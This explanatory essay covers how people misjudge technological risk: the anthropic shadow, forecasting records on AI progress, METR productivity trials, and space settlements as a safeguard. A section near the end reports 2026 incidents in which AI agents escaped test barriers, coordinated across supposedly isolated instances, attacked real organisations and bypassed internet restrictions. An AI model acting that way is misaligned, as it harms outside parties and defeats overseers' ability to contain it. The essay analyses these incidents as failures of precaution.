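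For most estimates, errors could as easily make a risk look too high as too low, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise. The bias is therefore confined to very small estimates. If experts put a risk at 10%, a one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the formula adds little to those claims. It would matter more for a claimed proof that AI was safe.

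Another objection is that the formula would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. Any that survived would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which was unlikely. Even then, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a billion, although arguments that share the same physics are never fully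 independent.

### What survivors don't see

The Earth's survival since the Large Hadron Collider began colliding protons in 2009 may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have observed the opposite result. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the dangers that could have killed them for this reason.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years each has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. There are then 550 planets with somebody left to study the rocks, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their record. Survivors who took that share as the true probability would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance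 of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The gap between this share and P grows as Q shrinks. If nobody ever survives the event, no observer's record will include it, however common it is. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave no observers.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates. He compares them to a man called Jacob who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Whenever it does, his dog has a known chance of barking, but it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents the death of all life. A geologist who has counted the eruptions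 should therefore trust the count, even though all of them were survivable.

If Thomas is right, a small example shows where the shadow argument goes wrong. Suppose the survivors' record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Life again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Which chance it favours | Odds |
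| --- | --- | --- |
| Life survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, the record shows one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right about the second row. Among survivors, even one eruption suggests that eruptions are fairly common. But survival is much stronger evidence that they are rare, and the two together favour a rate close to the recorded one.

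The dispute depends on whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. If the universe has so many planets that somebody would survive whether catastrophes are common or rare, one might think survivors learn nothing from being alive. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the anthropic shadow needs this assumption and also a very particular choice of "reference class", the group of observers from which people treat themselves as a random sample. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that such conclusions should be taken seriously only if they hold for different choices of reference class.

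Thomas asks what a safe observer on Mars would conclude from watching the Earth. She could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is clearly evidence for her. The geologist on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions and survival, and Thomas sees no reason why learning whether one is the observer or the geologist should change the estimate. This position seems stronger because it treats eruptions the same way as coins. But Thomas expects some philosophers to reject one step of the argument, which concerns chance events that affect how many observers exist.

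Ord and his co-authors say that the New York collider ran for five years on a flawed safety report, because the report treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for this selection effect. If Thomas is right, the report did not need to allow for it, and so is no longer one of the best examples of a flawed safety argument.

In any case, the anthropic shadow would explain little about new technologies. Ćirković and his co-authors are mainly concerned with natural hazards whose frequency people estimate from the Earth's record. The effect matters less when telescopes can count the dangerous asteroids directly, and it is slight for disasters that many people would survive. If a nuclear war since 1945 had a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leaving somebody to study the question, the formula implies that people would underestimate the probability of war by a factor of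 only 1.06.

People may underestimate the risk of extinction simply because humanity has never experienced it, as *cognitive biases* suggests. This explanation assumes only that people judge danger from memory, and needs no theory about observers. The habit should weaken when people reason from a mechanism, as physicists did when they worried, before any atomic bomb had exploded, that one might set fire to the air.

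### Reasons to fear too much

Other habits make people exaggerate danger. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic found that the more the public dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it, and that they most dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. Experts' rankings more closely matched the number of deaths per year.

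Dread is sometimes justified. A technology that kills nobody in most years but might one day kill a million looks safe in a table of annual deaths, but the public may still be right to fear it. Dread also protects people poorly against hazards that don't seem frightening. Petrol was familiar and useful, and the lead in it harmed children too slowly for people to notice.

Vivid examples distort judgement in a similar way. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, people judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed roughly fifteen times as many. The usual explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall a case, and newspapers report more crashes than strokes. Fiction may have the same effect for disasters that have never happened. It is easier to picture a robot uprising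 than the patients who would die because a medical technology came ten years late. But fiction may not always increase fear, since a silly film can make a real danger easier to laugh at.

Regulators have a more predictable reason for excessive caution. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of causing 500 deaths a year. On average it would save 900 − 50 = 850 lives a year. If the regulator approves the drug and people die, their families will know whom to blame, but nobody can identify the patients it would have saved if it is rejected. An official who wants to keep her job may therefore reject the drug, even if she would want it for her own family.

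Hindsight makes this worse. *cognitive biases* describes an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth in which students read about an obscure conflict of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas. The researchers told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group no outcome. Each of the four groups thought the outcome it was given had been more predictable than the fifth group did. Similarly, a regulator's reasonable gamble will look careless after it fails, and an official who expects this has another reason to refuse.

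This pressure weakens when the people harmed by delay can campaign against it. In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients protested outside the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency began to give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs. The pressure also depends on the regulator having the power to block a product. If a company can sell without permission, as makers of petrol additives largely could in the 1920s, officials' fear of blame has little effect and the seller's interest in quick results prevails. A society can therefore be too cautious about medicines while being careless about other chemicals.

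### When trial and error works

All these causes matter less if a society can find and correct its mistakes. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and tested another Comet's cabin in a water tank until it burst. They found that repeated changes of pressure had cracked the metal, and aircraft makers changed their designs. The harm was sudden, obvious and limited to the people on board, and airlines could ground the remaining aircraft while engineers looked for the cause. Manufacturers also had a strong reason to cooperate, because airlines would be unwilling to buy an aircraft that might break up.

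How soon the harm appears is especially important. If a drug kills one user in 1,000 within a month, a trial with 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one death, though doctors may still need more evidence to identify the drug as the cause. If it kills the same share after twenty years, a one-year trial will miss all of these deaths. By the time they begin, 100 million people may have taken the drug, in which case it would kill 100,000 of them.

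Some technologies are also easier to stop quickly than others. Armstrong considers the risk low when regulators or the manufacturer can rapidly fix a problem. He worries more about a large technology company introducing a popular but harmful product to a vast number of people at once, because users may resist its removal. Releasing the product in one city first would reveal some problems, but not those that appear only when nearly everybody uses it.

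People can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that kills them all, but they may learn from smaller accidents. Ord and his co-authors recommend checking whether a risk model also predicts the frequency of smaller, more common disasters. If a model predicts one minor leak from a laboratory every fifty years and there are five in ten years, its estimate for a major leak is probably too low as well. This works only when small and large accidents have similar causes. It could not test the risk that a particle collider would turn the Earth into a different kind of matter, because no smaller version of that disaster would happen first.

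## Is the present world misjudging AI?

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to check than most older technology forecasts, because many came with a probability and a date, and some of the dates have passed. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of its 172 questions.

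The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results before they happened. Three are scores on standard tests of language models. The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

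| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance may just be unlucky when it happens, but four such surprises are harder to excuse. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about one in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about one in 500, but this assumes the results were independent, and better language models lay behind all of them. If the four results always came together or not at all, the chance of all four could be as high as each group's lowest forecast, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for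 the experts. The superforecasters' record on AI therefore looks poor even on the most generous assumption, though the experts' results could more easily be bad luck.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* includes two cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and they guessed too low. He held another contest for 2023, after everybody had seen the first results, and they guessed too low again. AI experts did even worse in that comparison, but they did better than the superforecasters in the tournament. Neither group is reliably more accurate than the other, but both have guessed too low. This looks like bias, although the contests share some tests and so are not independent evidence.

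### The same people were too hopeful about climate technology

The tournament's participants did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more that year than they did. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

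The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be due less to their knowledge than to a habit of expecting a lot from their own field.

All of these errors are about when a technology arrives, since a test score or a price on a given date measures how far the technology has come, not what it has done to society. As in Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, it mattered whether a technology handled information or had physical effects. Software came sooner than people expected and machinery came later. This would be a systematic error if it held generally, but a handful of questions in two fields is too few to show that it does.

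Individual participants also did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

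The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run danger deserve more trust. The experts had estimated a much higher risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters had, and months of argument did not settle the disagreement. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This may only mean that predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead takes a different skill from judging what AI might do by 2100. Although most participants underestimated AI's progress, people who worry about AI can't yet claim that their opponents have been shown to be bad forecasters.

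The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months.

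The results behind the average vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI has since found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct answers, which may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

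How accurate the forecast looks also depends on which version of it is compared with the measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Progress on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the forecasting group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

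In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, so the new grade does not necessarily mean that AI sped up. The people who wrote the scenario produced both grades, though they published their calculations. The scenario also describes one possible course of events rather than a best estimate. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had put his own median for a superhuman AI programmer at 2030, later than the forecasting model's December 2028.

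Most of the shortfall is an error about when AI advances would arrive, but part of it is an error about the present. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping software researchers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its trial of AI tools when the scenario came out. By late 2025, AI was helping about as much as the scenario had assumed it was at the start of the year. The scenario also predicted that the public would become more concerned with AI than it has, at least according to the survey the group had chosen to measure this.

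Another 2025 exercise also had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's developments. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half the actual amount. Revenue is better evidence of a technology's effects than a test score, because customers pay for products that they find useful or at least hope will be.

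### Tests and real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks popular charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer systems give task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

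Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring a task. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who may be new to the code, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, gaps of about three and four times would remain. Naam suggests that tests tend to use tidy problems that a computer can mark, while real research is full of unclear aims and unexpected obstacles.

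A gap of this size would matter little if AI improved equally fast on both kinds of task. Even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, so if the length of task AI could handle doubled every four months, AI would match today's test results on real work in a little over two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October 2026 the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the charts predicted.

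This is useful evidence because it concerns work that people wanted done. But five months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed along with the AI. If researchers hand over harder work whenever a new system arrives, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the system improves. Suppose AI succeeds on 80% of hour-long tasks in June and can do 95% of those same tasks by October. It may still succeed on only 80% in October if researchers now give it hour-long tasks they would previously have kept for themselves. Averages are also a poor guide to the best results, such as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge.

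Researchers also disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Naam reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that research done with AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If METR is right, people who look only at how AI performs on ordinary tasks may be underestimating one of its most important effects.

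### What experts expect now

The tournament's organisers have since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, meaning AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Together, the experts' two figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

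The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In its August update, one of its forecasters gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 there would be an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This is an easier milestone than the panel's AGI, and the forecast assumes that only technical difficulty slows development. Even so, the two sets of forecasts probably can't both be right. Programming could be automated by 2030 and the last office job not until 2050, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that matches top experts at almost everything to follow automated programming fairly soon.

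The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that recent test results show the Institute's median expert substantially underestimating progress. However, this is again a judgement about tests, and Naam's figures are a reason not to assume that work will change as quickly.

Forecasts of AGI have also shifted suspiciously. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of several groups of forecasters, found that all of them had brought their estimates forward in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. Forecasters who can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier should already have changed this year's. Estimates should normally drift slightly later with each year that passes without AGI. For example, if someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2036, their average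 date is around the middle of 2031, but if it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the average moves to about 2033. A general shift towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters had been expecting AGI too late. It doesn't prove that they still are, because they may now have corrected too far.

The wording of such surveys also needs care. The Institute had to revise its account of an early question in which panellists predicted how the panel would later judge AI's progress. If every panellist were certain that 30% of the panel would call progress "rapid", the average answer would be 30%. That figure would describe a predicted split in opinion, not a 30% chance that progress will be rapid.

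The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major deadly event by 2050. If they are right and governments are unprepared, the error would be in the response, since it would be hard to say that nobody foresaw the effects.

AI may eventually help people make better forecasts. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports a July analysis by the Institute that suggested AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of superforecasters, has been sceptical of such comparisons. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said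 About ForecastBench* complained that the Institute's summary of an earlier survey left out important detail. The Cup's questions had answers within months, so success on them is little evidence that AI can foresee a technology's effects over decades, which forecasters of any kind get almost no practice at predicting.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge what AI is doing for them now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

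Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they thought it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, even though Becker and colleagues offered to pay them for accuracy. Experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

This was an unusually clear error about effects, because the programmers were wrong about something that had already happened to them. They could not easily notice the error because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

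The trial can't show that AI was useless to programmers in general. It involved few people, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anything from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left AI less room to help. Fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. Becker and colleagues caution that later systems might well speed up the same people on the same work.

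METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it gave "a speedup of -18%" for the original group and one of -4% for the new group. The minus signs have caused confusion, since a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. The definition in the first study settles the matter:

S = (average time with AI allowed) ÷ (average time without AI) − 1

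If AI reduces a 100-minute task to 82 minutes, S = 0.82 − 1 = −18%, so a negative number means that AI saved time. METR reported the first trial's result as +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. Domenic, a programmer who took part, wrote the same interval as −40% to −2%, using minus signs for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project correctly reads the second experiment as showing that programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, since 1/0.96 is about 1.04 and 1/0.82 is about 1.2.

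The evidence that AI went from slowing programmers down to speeding them up is weak. The intervals ran from −38% to +9% for the original group and from −15% to +9% for the new one, so both include zero. More importantly, some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

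Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Five take an hour each with or without AI, and the other five take four hours each without it and one hour with it. AI would reduce her total from 25 hours to ten. If she keeps the second five out of the experiment because she might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, the experiment will show that AI saves no time.

METR thinks its second experiment probably understates the benefit for this reason, and that AI was making programmers faster by early 2026, though it can't say by how much. Some programmers also had several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) working at once while they did something else, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task.

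Asking people directly avoids these problems but brings back the original one, that they may not know. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, since people may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. The median answers to three versions of that question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

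Looking back, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down programmers in the first trial. The respondents did different work from those programmers, so the estimate could still be right. But METR found other signs of exaggeration. It looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they had learned to distrust their impressions or because AI helps less with their work.

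Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The results are therefore better evidence of what technical workers believe than of how much AI helps them. Those beliefs still have consequences. A company that cuts its staff because employees say they work three times as fast will have made an error of response if their work is only 1.4 times as valuable.

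### Agents that got out of their tests

AI companies have misjudged their own precautions too. They test whether their systems can break into computers, and in 2026 the barriers they relied on to keep those systems away from real targets during the tests failed several times.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test between 11 and 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed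 to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer, but on 20 September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

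These were mostly errors of response. The companies were running the tests because they already suspected that their systems could break into computers, so they can't have been entirely surprised that the systems could. They misjudged whether their barriers would hold. In the Hugging Face case they may also have misjudged effects, because they had not planned for the agents to work together on such a scale. Most of the danger may come from the chance that an assumption is wrong, as with the safety reports that Ord and his co-authors discuss.

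The companies found faults before anything worse happened, published what they had learned and changed their methods, which one could see as trial and error working as it should. But a company can't learn from an accident until it knows the accident has happened. Aircraft makers learned from the Comet crashes because nobody could miss them. Anthropic's earliest breach, however, went undisclosed for about three months, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had connected it with its own test. A few known escapes, like other famous cases, also aren't enough to estimate how often such barriers fail.

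Even forecasters who expected rapid progress in AI were too optimistic about security. In *AI 2027*, the leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project now doubts that any real company has reached that level, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure against today's AI agents. It says they may be better at protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft.

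## Could settlements in space protect humanity from catastrophe?

A society that can't foresee what a technology will do, or be sure of containing it, can still try to ensure that one mistake doesn't kill everybody. This is the argument for settling other worlds. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), arguing that asteroids and comets threaten every inhabited planet sooner or later, so no civilisation can last unless it spreads beyond its own. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has since made the argument famous. According to Estado de Minas' *O plano de Elon Musk para salvar a humanidade* (2026), in 2015 he advocated sending up to a million people to Mars, and a year later he described the planet as collective life insurance.

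Space settlements appeal as a safeguard mainly because they could protect humanity even from a technological danger that every expert had missed. While everyone lives on Earth, one bad enough event can end humanity, whatever its cause. An independent population elsewhere would survive and might later resettle the Earth.

How much a second planet helps depends on resettlement and on whether disasters strike both planets. The table assumes, for illustration, that each planet has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its whole population.

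| Arrangement | Average time until nobody is left |
| --- | --- |
| One planet | 1,000 years |
| Two planets, no resettlement | 1,500 years |
| Two planets, and survivors take 200 years on average to resettle the other | 4,000 years |
| The same, but a tenth of the disasters strike both | 3,250 years |
| The same, but half of the disasters strike both | 1,750 years |

If a settled planet lasts 1,000 years on average, adding a second raises humanity's expected lifetime to only 1,500 years without resettlement, because the first loss comes after an average of 500 years and the remaining planet lasts another 1,000. Most of the benefit comes from resettlement, since the survivors have a five in six chance of repopulating the lost planet before they die out too. But if half of all disasters strike both planets, three quarters of the gain over a single planet disappears.

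The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave another reason to settle space soon in a 1993 paper in *Nature*. If we observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls within the middle 95% of its lifetime, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. For human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993, it gives between ten months and about 1,250 years. Gott concluded that people should settle other worlds while they still have the rockets to do it. His method ignores everything known about budgets, politics and dangers, so it is a weak guide to how long spaceflight will last, but he is right that people could lose the chance.

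### With supplies and without them

A settlement protects humanity only if it could survive indefinitely after supplies from Earth stopped. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they rely on rockets for food and spare parts and would have to come home if deliveries ended. Martian settlers who relied on deliveries would have no home to return to after a catastrophe on Earth.

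To survive permanent isolation from Earth, a settlement must be able to make all its essential goods. If it needs 1,000 kinds and can make 990 of them, it will fail when one of the other ten runs out. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) puts the life of vehicles, computers and robots at about ten years. Stocks might therefore sustain a settlement through a war that stopped launches for five years, but not through one that ended them permanently.

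Estimates of how many people a settlement needs run from 22 to a million, largely because researchers have asked different questions. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest figure, based on a week-by-week simulation of a mining colony. Each simulated settler has a personality type, an ability to cope with stress and two skills. Settlers pair up for jobs that need a particular mix of skills, and accidents, missed deliveries and difficult companions can damage their health. The researchers considered a colony stable if it kept at least ten people for 28 years, or got back to ten within about 18 months of falling below. The smallest colony to meet this standard began with 22 people.

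However, colonies of 26 and 38 failed. Four extra people should not make a colony fail, so luck probably affected the results, which came from only five runs. Choosing the smallest colony that passed also makes a low estimate more likely. If colonies of 10, 14, 18 and 22 each had one chance in four of passing by luck, at least one would pass 68% of the time. Every colony that began with 42 or more people passed, so 42 is a safer estimate from the same results.

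More importantly, this colony never has to manage alone. It starts with three years of food, and a ship is due every 78 weeks with about 18 tonnes more for 22 people. That is about every 18 months, although good opportunities to fly to Mars normally come only about every 26 months because of the planets' positions. Each ship may also bring four new settlers, up to 72 over the 28 years. Arguello and colleagues were mainly interested in personalities, and found that only the "agreeable" type lasted to the end. In Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars*, Salotti said that 22 people could not build and run an autonomous colony.

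His own estimate of 110 is for a settlement without help from Earth. It comes from comparing the work settlers must do with the time they have. Let r be the hours a person living alone would need for some activity in a Martian year, and n the number of settlers. People can share a water plant, or specialise in making glass, so each person's share of the work falls to r/n^α, where α lies between 0 (no saving) and 1. The settlement can survive if each person's shares of all the activities total less than the time that person has for work.

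A lone settler would need to work about 58,700 hours in a Martian year, which has only 16,487 hours. Making metal objects would take 5,640 of the hours needed. With 100 settlers, it would take each person only about 356 hours (5,640 divided by 100^α, with α = 0.6). The time each person spends raising children and caring for the sick falls much less as the settlement grows, so with 110 settlers about half of all the work is social.

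Salotti's minimum of 110 settlers is less precise than it looks. He allows ten hours a day for sleeping, eating and hygiene, and deducts a quarter of the working time because children and old people do less. That should leave 14/24 × 3/4, or 43.75%, of the settlers' time for work. The paper uses 31.25%, apparently because Salotti took three quarters of the ten hours of rest instead of the other fourteen. With the paper's published list of activities, 31.25% gives a minimum of about 250 people and 43.75% gives about 93, so neither produces 110. If α for energy and industry were 0.45 instead of 0.6, which is within the paper's stated uncertainty, the minimum of 93 would rise to more than 200. Salotti also assumes that settlers could make spacesuits and solar cells without computers or robots. His method is more useful than the figure of 110, which he calls a rough estimate.

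Other estimates concern reproduction. Salotti cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi in which a group could survive a multi-generation voyage if it began with more than 98 people. *Mars Colonization* reports Impey's estimate that long-term survival needs at least 5,000 people, and points out that births would eventually have to replace immigration as the main source of new settlers.

SpaceX hopes to carry 100 people per ship, which Salotti considers optimistic. At that rate, 110 settlers would need two ships, 5,000 would need 50, and Musk's proposed million would need 10,000, not counting cargo, so building a settlement could take a long time. If it took 60 years to become self-sufficient and the risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over a century, 60% of the risk would come before the settlement could survive without Earth. If the risk came mainly from an AI built within 30 years, nearly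 all of it would come before then.

### Which dangers would it cover?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The last column of the table is a judgement about a settlement on Mars that is already self-sufficient.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Would the settlement survive? |
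| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost certainly |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless it took part |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, if the disease showed itself within months |
| AI that acts against human interests | 1 in 10 | Doubtful |

On these figures, a settlement protects best against the least likely danger, an asteroid impact. An impact on Earth would leave Mars untouched, but astronomers have already found nearly all the nearby asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nuclear war is more likely, and a self-sufficient settlement would escape the smoke and cold that followed. A settlement that depended on Earth would not be safe, because a war could destroy the launch sites and factories it relied on, as Salotti points out.

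In a July 2026 post, Musk defended the idea that a settlement on Mars could protect against pandemics and AI. *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* (2026) gives the post in Russian. He argued that the journey of about six months works as a quarantine. He also said that people might be able to stop a computer virus or an AI attack, because it would take 4 to 20 minutes to reach Mars even at the speed of light. He did not claim complete protection, and told a critic, "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, a retailer's blog post. In the quarantine post, he added that lowering the risk was not his main reason for going, since the idea of exploration inspired him far more.

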